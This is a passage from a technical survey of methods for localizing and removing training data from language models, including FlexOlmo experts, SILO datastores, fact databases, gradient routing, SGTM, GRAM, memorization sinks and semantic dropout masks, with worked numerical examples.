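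Deleting an owner's expert and router entry leaves the same network that the developer would have built from the other datasets, provided the developer skipped an optional last step. Without that step, each expert and router entry depends only on the public text and one owner's data. In the optional step, the owners pick public documents that resemble their private ones, and the developer tunes all the router entries on those documents together. The news collection then influences the other experts' entries through the choice of documents, so an exact withdrawal would require tuning again without the news owner's selection. The optional step raised the average score by only 1.1 points, both with four experts and with eight.

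As with SISA, the guarantee only compares one FlexOlmo model with another. In the smaller setup, a mixture of experts trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5, and FlexOlmo scored 47.8. Joint training used about twice as much compute, so training the parts separately may not explain the whole gap. A joint model trained on half the data, with the same compute as FlexOlmo, scored 46.3.

The unit of removal is a whole dataset, so to correct one news article, the owner has to retrain the news expert, which took 50 billion tokens of training. No part of the public text can be removed this way, because every expert was trained against the public model. A classifier separated the news articles from the public web text, so any article it missed would stay in the model after the news expert was deleted. Deletion also affects only the developer's copy, so anyone who has already downloaded the news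 expert still has it.

Other modular designs are harder to take apart. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) combines experts by averaging their weights in the shared layers. If three experts have values of 2, 4 and 9 for one shared weight, the average is 5. Deleting the third expert without changing the average to 3 would leave a trace of its data. *EMO* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo's predefined domains can be ambiguous, and instead lets the router choose a pool of experts for each document during joint training. The experts specialise without labels, but different documents can use the same expert, so deleting an expert doesn't guarantee the removal of any particular text.

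### Keeping text and facts outside the weights

A developer can also keep the removable data in a datastore that the model searches as it generates text. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put copyrighted or otherwise restricted text in a datastore. In the more successful version, the model searches the datastore for contexts similar to the current one and uses the words that followed them to help predict the next word.

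Deleting a passage from the store takes almost no compute, and a developer can correct one by overwriting it. For text that never trained the weights, these edits meet the definition of training set localization exactly, if "training" on the text means putting it in the store. Across 14 kinds of text, the datastore closed 90% of the gap in prediction quality between SILO's weights alone and Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text. This test measured only text prediction, so it doesn't show that a model can acquire a skill such as arithmetic from a store. SILO's weights may also contain personal information, because Min and colleagues didn't filter it out of the permissive text.

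Limited memory language models separate facts from the rest of the text within each document and keep them in a database. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a language model to mark facts in Wikipedia and copy 54.6 million of them into the database. Each entry pairs an entity and a relation with a value, such as a drug and its dose with "7 mg". During training, the value appears in the text as the result of a database lookup but doesn't count toward the loss, so the model learns to make the lookup and training does little to make it memorise the value.

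The largest of these models had only 382 million parameters. Sources supported 31.9% of the facts in biographies it wrote, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for one with 7 billion parameters. Deleting database entries passed TOFU's statistical test without harming the model's other abilities. *Co-LMLM* (2026), a later version, also passed.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked where surviving answers come from. They deleted facts together with all their known aliases, then asked about each fact with the database on and with it off. With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 tests, or about 13 times. With it on, the result depended on what else the database contained:

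| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Released Wikipedia database | About 46% | 0.7% |
| One entry per fact | About 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under aliases | About 33% | 6.2% |
| Added entries with the same subject and a different answer | About 46% | 7.2% |
| Added entries with the same answer | About 33% | 13.6% |

In the last row, the model kept about two-fifths of its earlier accuracy. After someone deletes the entry for the capital of the United States, another entry giving Washington, D.C. as the seat of government can still supply the answer. Raeesi and Roed count this as a failure to forget, but it is what the definition of T′ requires if the second entry wasn't in S.

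The near-zero score with the database off is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the weights hold none of the masked facts. These models learned to look facts up, so they may fail to state something that their weights partly hold. A relearning test would be more demanding. The masking also covers only the values, so the model still trains on the rest of the sentence and on the lookup, which names the entity and the relation. If the text came from a medical record, deleting the diagnosis from the database could leave the weights with the patient's name and the fact that a diagnosis existed.

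### What separation costs

The routes differ in how small a piece of data they can remove and in how much the parts of the model can learn from one another:

| Route | Unit of removal | What the result equals | Extra cost | Learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint replay | One example | The recorded run with S's slots left empty | Logs, checkpoints and most of a run if S is scattered | None |
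| SISA | One example | The same ensemble trained on T′ | Every model runs for every answer | Each model learns from one shard |
| Merged fine-tuning | One user's data | The same merge without that user | Repeatable fine-tuning, plus masks | Users share only the pretrained model |
| FlexOlmo | One dataset | The same combination without that dataset, if the router isn't tuned jointly | A larger network | Experts share only the public model |
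| Text datastore | One passage | The same weights with the altered store | Storage and a search during use | The weights learn nothing from stored text |
| Fact database | One fact | Unproven, since the surrounding text trained the weights | Marking up the training text and lookups during use | The weights learn little from the stored values |

Replay doesn't separate the training data, so it loses no learning, but for the same reason it saves little compute when S is scattered. The other methods save compute to the extent that the parts are trained independently. If a page on drug interactions would help a model learn from a page on dosage, putting the two in different shards loses that benefit, even if no one ever asks for a removal.

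It therefore makes sense to separate only the data that seem likely to need removal. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest doing this in SISA by putting data from users who are likely to withdraw in small shards. The medical records could go into a datastore or an expert of their own, since a hospital's files arrive together and are obviously sensitive. This plan doesn't suit the wrong dose, because the error is on ordinary web pages that nobody had reason to set apart. If a few thousand such pages are scattered across 20 random shards, the developer has to retrain all 20, and if they are in FlexOlmo's public text, the developer has to start again from the public model.

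## Training one network so that data can be localized later

Separate shards and experts are easy to delete because they learn little from one another. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping everything in one network instead. Chosen text can change only a reserved part of the weights, which the developer can delete later.

### How gradient routing works

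The method has four steps:

1. Label the data. The developer marks the text that may need removal, either as whole documents or as single tokens.
2. Reserve some parameters for that text, for example by adding extra neurons to several layers.
3. Train the network, but mask the gradient on marked text. The mask usually multiplies the gradient by 1 for the reserved parameters and by 0 for the parameters it protects.
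4. Delete the reserved parameters, then train briefly on the other data to repair the damage.

The mask affects only the updates. When the network predicts marked text, it still uses all its parameters.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. They chose to remove every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. When they labelled all of these stories, filtering them out before training gave the removal that was hardest to reverse by retraining. When they left some unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of the unwanted stories. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

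In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the damage was general at first. After a little training on web text and then on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on web text. The model recovered much better on ordinary text than on virology, though two examples are a weak attempt at relearning.

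### Absorption

Gradient routing can work better than filtering out the labeled text when some of the unwanted text is unlabeled, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the labeled text has trained the reserved neurons, these neurons also help to predict similar unlabeled text. The loss on that text is then already low, so training on it changes the rest of the network less.

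The straight line shows the effect if its slope is split into a general part u and a reserved part v, so that y = (u + v)x. Suppose the data contain two copies of (3, 7), and the developer marks only one. With the usual step size of 0.05, the marked copy raises v from 0 to 2.1. The line then predicts 6.3 at x = 3, so the unmarked copy moves u by only 0.21. The unmarked copy would have moved u by 2.1 if the developer had filtered out the marked copy, or if the unmarked copy had come first.

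Absorption seems to require the reserved neurons to take part in predicting unmarked text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design that uses separate experts for marked and unmarked text. When the labels were incomplete, deleting the expert for marked text removed none of the unwanted knowledge.

The reserved part can also absorb text that the developer wants to keep. When Cloud and colleagues routed the token "California" to one dimension of a model's internal state, that dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Absorption helps a developer who wants to remove a whole topic but can't find every page about it. But it is an error under the definition of training set localization, because pages outside S belong to T′ and should still influence M′.

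### Why deletion can leave a trace

Deleting the reserved parameters doesn't undo their effect on the rest of the network. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) tests a strict version of gradient masking, in which repeated text updates only the reserved neurons and all other text updates only the general ones. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one, and deleting the reserved neurons harmed it more as training went on. The paper also proves, for a simplified two-layer network, that deletion doesn't recover the model that training without the repeated text would have produced.

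The reverse-order run shows why. The step on (3, 7) sets v to 2.1. The steps on (2, 3) and (1, 2) then change u, but the errors they correct include the effect of v, so u ends at −0.226. Deleting v leaves a slope of −0.226, whereas a run without (3, 7) would have ended at 0.74. Subtracting the step on (3, 7) gave the same wrong slope.

Switching v off while the network trains on the other two points removes the error. Then u moves to 0.6 and then to 0.74, exactly as in a run that never included (3, 7).

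### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, added this switch to gradient routing. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Reserved parameters during prediction | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Marked for possible removal | On | Reserved only |
| Confirmed as text to keep | Off | General only |
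| Unlabelled | On | All |

The unlabelled text makes absorption possible, but it also restores some of the trace. In the example above, if (2, 3) is unlabelled and (1, 2) is confirmed, u ends at −0.016 instead of 0.74.

SGTM also changes where the mask acts. Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient as it passed back through the reserved layers, so earlier layers lost part of their training signal too. Shilov and colleagues compute every gradient normally and set the unwanted ones to zero just before the update. The difference was large in their Wikipedia experiment, where a model trained with the older method ended with about the same losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through training.

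The first SGTM experiment used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In each layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units were reserved for Spanish. Whenever some Spanish text was unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did, but the resulting model was slightly worse at English.

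Leakage is the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to train on to predict Spanish as well as the model does after deletion, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, since every missed token trains the whole model.

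Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but the range is narrow. Two languages are also relatively easy to separate because they share few words, while pages that give the right and wrong doses of a drug use nearly the same words.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic, so an article about medicine could still contain biology. They labelled a random 10% of the other articles as text to keep and left the rest unlabelled. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

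SGTM raised the loss on biology more than either filter did. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach each one. On biology, the figure was 99% for SGTM and 95% to 96% for the filters. The other subjects show the trade-offs:

| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
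| Culture, geography, history and society | 5% | −10% | −15% |

A negative figure means the model did better than an ordinary one. The filtered models trained for the same number of steps, so more of their training was on general topics.

Shilov and colleagues count a higher loss on biology as a success because they want to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. A developer who wants M′ has to compare the result with a retrained reference instead. If S is the set of articles that the classifier marked as biology, the model trained with the weak filter is such a reference. The SGTM model performed worse than this reference on biology and much worse on neighbouring subjects, so SGTM removed too much for this purpose.

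Biology knowledge was harder to restore after SGTM than after RMU, a method that corrupts a trained model's internal representations of the unwanted text. When the researchers trained each model further on biology, the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed about 92 million biology tokens to reach the loss of an ordinary model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the RMU model needed only 13 million.

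Reserving so little of the network also limited what the model could learn. An ordinary model would have needed 85% less compute to reach the loss on biology that this model had before deletion. Training is therefore less efficient even if the developer never deletes anything. Letting biology data update more of the shared weights greatly reduced this inefficiency, and deletion still removed most of what the model had learned about biology.

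### More topics and larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a method that uses a large core on all text and reserves a small module for each of several topics. GRAM switches on a topic's module for text about that topic. It also occasionally switches on a random module during ordinary text, so that the core works with or without a module. With four modules, one training run gives 16 combinations, while filtering the data would need 16 runs.

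They compared GRAM with models trained on filtered data, which makes their results useful evidence about retrain equivalence. The table shows scores for a model with 26 million parameters that learned from children's stories on many topics. A score of 0.78 means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss after 78% of its training:

| Text | GRAM | Filtered models |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.94 | 0.96 |
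| Topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Topics removed | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Topics removed, after retraining on a few examples | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The average losses are very close, but models with the same average loss can still differ in their answers to particular questions. Increasing the number of topics from 4 to 20 made removal only modestly worse.

In a model with 800 million parameters, the modules held knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. GRAM again came close to filtering when all the text had labels. When only half the text had labels, the removed topics scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, where lower means better removal. GRAM also stayed close to filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Ward, Hu and colleagues have since applied gradient routing to small sets of parameters added to finished models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, in *Gradient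 Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026).

GRAM has a setting that controls how often text about a topic may also update the core's shared weights. Raising it helps the model learn the topic but weakens the separation. In the 800-million-parameter model, the setting was 0.5, so about half of the batches of virology text also updated the core. This may be harmless for a developer who wants to remove skill at virology, but it is unsuitable for medical records because a patient's diagnosis could enter the core without noticeably changing the average loss.

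### Memorization sinks

Ghosal and colleagues designed memorization sinks for text that appears so many times that a network learns it word for word. The method needs no topic labels. It gives each sequence an identifier, shared by all its copies. Part of each layer is shared by all text, and the rest is a pool of sink neurons. The identifier determines which sink neurons are active, both when the network predicts the sequence and when it updates its weights.

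Many texts teach general patterns such as grammar, so they reinforce those patterns in the shared neurons. Other texts don't reinforce the exact wording of one story, and an ordinary network partly forgets it between copies and then relearns it. Sink neurons are active less often, so other text interferes with them less and the wording accumulates there. The shared neurons also train with many different combinations of sinks, so they learn to depend less on any particular sink.

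In a small experiment, Ghosal and colleagues repeated 100 stories 128 times among 20,000 others. An ordinary model memorized the repeated stories almost perfectly. In their own model, deleting the sinks raised the loss on these stories to about two-thirds of its level in a model that hadn't memorized them, while the loss on new stories stayed close to that of an ordinary model. With models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deletion closed at least half of the gap between repeated stories and new ones. The method still worked when 10% of the repeated copies had a wrong identifier, but isolation was much weaker at 50%.

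Deleting the sinks doesn't produce the same model as training without the repeated stories, because the shared neurons keep the general patterns they learned from those stories, as Ghosal and colleagues intended. Deleting sinks could help with a medical record that appears many times, although the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could still extract the text. It wouldn't help with a wrong dose that appears on many pages in different words. Each page would have its own identifier, so the shared neurons would learn the dose as a pattern common to all the pages.

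The experiments also deleted the whole pool of sink neurons, so they didn't test removing a single document. In the main setup, each sequence used 30% of them, so any two unrelated sequences would have about 30% of their sinks in common. Deleting one sequence's sinks would therefore damage the memory of every other sequence.

Gradient routing, SGTM and memorization sinks can remove only what the developer set apart before training, which is a marked topic for the first two and the exact wording of repeated text for memorization sinks.

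### Semantic dropout masks

Dar proposes semantic dropout masks so that the developer can wait until after training to choose what to remove. Each input gets its own small set of weights, and similar inputs use similar sets. Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns basic language from a small, clean collection of text, and its weights are then frozen. In the second, it trains on a full corpus, but only a new set of adaptation weights can change. These start at zero, and the network adds them to the frozen weights.

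For each input x in the second stage, training works as follows:

1. An encoder turns x into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Inputs with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A hashing step turns this list into a mask M(x), which contains a 1 or a 0 for every adaptation weight.
3. The network predicts x with the weights

W(x) = W_frozen + M(x) ⊙ W_adapt

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries.

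4. The update changes only the adaptation weights whose mask value is 1.

The hashing step multiplies the encoder's list by a random table, R, and looks at the sign of each result. Suppose R has four rows, (1, 1), (1, −2), (−1, 1) and (2, −1), one for each adaptation weight:

| Input | Encoder's list | Results | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page about a drug | (3, 1) | 4, 1, −2, 5 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Another page about the drug | (5, 2) | 7, 1, −3, 8 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
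| Football report | (−1, 2) | 1, −5, 3, −4 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

The two drug pages get the same mask, and the football report shares only one weight with them. Using the sign of each result switches on about half of the weights on average. Dar wants a much smaller fraction, p. The developer could get this by switching on a weight only when its result is above a high threshold. If the results follow a normal distribution, a threshold 3.7 standard deviations above the mean gives p = 1/10,000.

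To find a behaviour after training, the developer collects some examples of it and averages their masks. If three examples have the masks (1, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0), the averages are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.67. A threshold of 0.5 selects the first, second and fourth weights, while a threshold of 0.9 selects only the first. A lower threshold selects more of the weights involved in the behaviour, but also more weights that serve something else. The developer can then set the selected weights to zero or retrain them on different text.

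Since Dar reported no experiments, the closest evidence may come from *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), in which Roland and colleagues describe using sparse masks to isolate a large number of individual facts at a single model size. That would suggest that isolation can work at a much finer level than a few topics, but it doesn't test Dar's encoder or hashing step.

Computing the masks could also take a lot of work. With 8 billion adaptation weights and an encoder that produces 1,000 numbers, multiplying by R takes 8 trillion multiplications per input. A model with 8 billion parameters does about as many to process 1,000 tokens. Masking whole neurons instead of single weights would greatly reduce the number of multiplications.

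### How much two inputs share

Dar argues that unrelated inputs would barely interfere with each other. If each input uses a random fraction p of the weights, two unrelated inputs share a fraction p² of them. At p = 1/10,000, this is one weight in 100 million. In a network with 8 billion adaptation weights, each input would use 800,000 of them and share about 80 with any unrelated input.

This calculation is correct for one pair of inputs, but training involves far more than two. With a billion inputs, each weight would be active for about

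1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100,000

of them. No weight would belong to a single page. The table shows how the numbers change with p for the same network and a billion unrelated inputs. The last column gives the share of adaptation weights that the developer would set to zero when removing 3,000 unrelated pages:

| p | Weights used by each input | Weights shared by two inputs | Inputs that update each weight | Weights set to zero |
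|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 800,000 | 80 | 100,000 | 26% |
| 1/1,000 | 8 million | 8,000 | 1 million | 95% |
| 1/100 | 80 million | 800,000 | 10 million | Almost all |

Removing a single page at p = 1/10,000 seems fairly safe, but the damage adds up quickly over repeated removals. Setting the page's 800,000 weights to zero erases all of its direct updates, and any unrelated input loses only about 80 of its own 800,000 weights. Each zeroed weight also held updates from about 100,000 other inputs, which a model trained on T′ would have kept. The damage from one removal is small only because it is spread over so many inputs. After the developer removes 3,000 unrelated pages, every other input has lost about a quarter of its adaptation weights.

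A smaller p would improve isolation but leave each input with less capacity. At p = 1/10,000, everything the network stores about a page beyond basic language has to fit in 800,000 of the 8 billion adaptation weights. At most 10,000 inputs could have sets of that size without overlap, and dividing the weights equally among a billion inputs would give each input eight.

Related inputs share many more active weights, and Dar wants them to, because this would let what the model learns from one input help with another. Suppose the table is random, the threshold is high, and similarity runs from 0 for unrelated inputs to 1 for identical ones. At p = 1/10,000, two inputs with an encoder similarity of 0.5 would share about 2.3% of their active weights, and two with a similarity of 0.9 would share about 36%. Deleting one page's weights would therefore seriously damage what the model learned from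 similar pages.

This is a fundamental problem for removing the wrong dose. An encoder that groups pages by meaning would give almost the same list to a page that recommends 70 milligrams and an otherwise identical page that recommends 7. The two pages would train nearly the same weights, so deleting the error would also delete much of what the model learned from the correct pages. Removing one patient's record could also damage what the model learned from other patients with the same illness. The masks would separate medicine from football well, but a developer could do that with ordinary topic labels.

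### Leakage and generalization

Dar expects leakage to be worst for behaviours that often occur together. If many pages mention both a drug and a disease, the weights for both are active at once, and each set can adapt to information in the other. He points out that the problem is worse in gradient routing, because every input uses all of the weights and the mask only limits which ones change. The straight-line example supports him, because the error in u came from adapting to v.

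He also worries that isolating tasks would reduce transfer between them, as happens with separate shards. Ghosal and colleagues saw a version of this in a model that learned more slowly when they masked its gradients strictly.

As a possible remedy, he suggests giving each input two masks. A narrow mask selects the weights that the input can change, and a wider one selects weights that it can use but not change. Training on a page about one drug could then use the weights for general pharmacology without changing them. If the drug's own weights were later deleted, the remaining pharmacology weights would contain no direct updates from that page.

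The protection works in only one direction, because training would fit the drug's weights to the pharmacology weights as they were at the time. If the developer later removed or corrected some of the pharmacology, the drug's weights would no longer match the pharmacology weights. Two masks also don't separate the right dose from the wrong one, since the pages giving the two doses would still have almost the same narrow mask.

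### How much of the altered model each method provides

Each of these methods would provide only part of A(S, S′):

| Method | What the developer can remove | What the result resembles | Possible way to add S′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM | A topic marked before training | A model trained without that topic, judged by average loss | Retrain the reserved part |
| Memorization sinks | The exact wording of repeated text | A model that learned from the text without memorizing all of it | Train again with new identifiers |
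| Semantic dropout masks | Any set chosen after training, in principle | Unknown | Retrain the selected weights |

The experiments with these methods test removal, so the last column is inferred from their designs. Substitution should be easiest with GRAM. The developer could erase a medical module, correct the medical text and retrain the module while the core stays frozen. In the 800-million-parameter model, each topic had about 40 million training tokens and the core had 16 billion, so retraining one module would take a small fraction of the original compute. But the developer would have to retrain on the whole topic even to correct a few pages, and any errors that had reached the core would remain.

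Even with a clean core, the result could differ from a run on T′. In the straight-line example with v switched off for the other points, u ends at 0.74. If the developer then resets v to 0 and trains it on the corrected point (3, 5), v becomes 0.834 and the full slope is 1.574. If (3, 5) had replaced (3, 7) from the start, v would have learned from it while u was still 0 and become 1.5, for a full slope of 2.24. Deleting the old example was exact in this case, but the effect of adding its replacement depended on when the network learned it.
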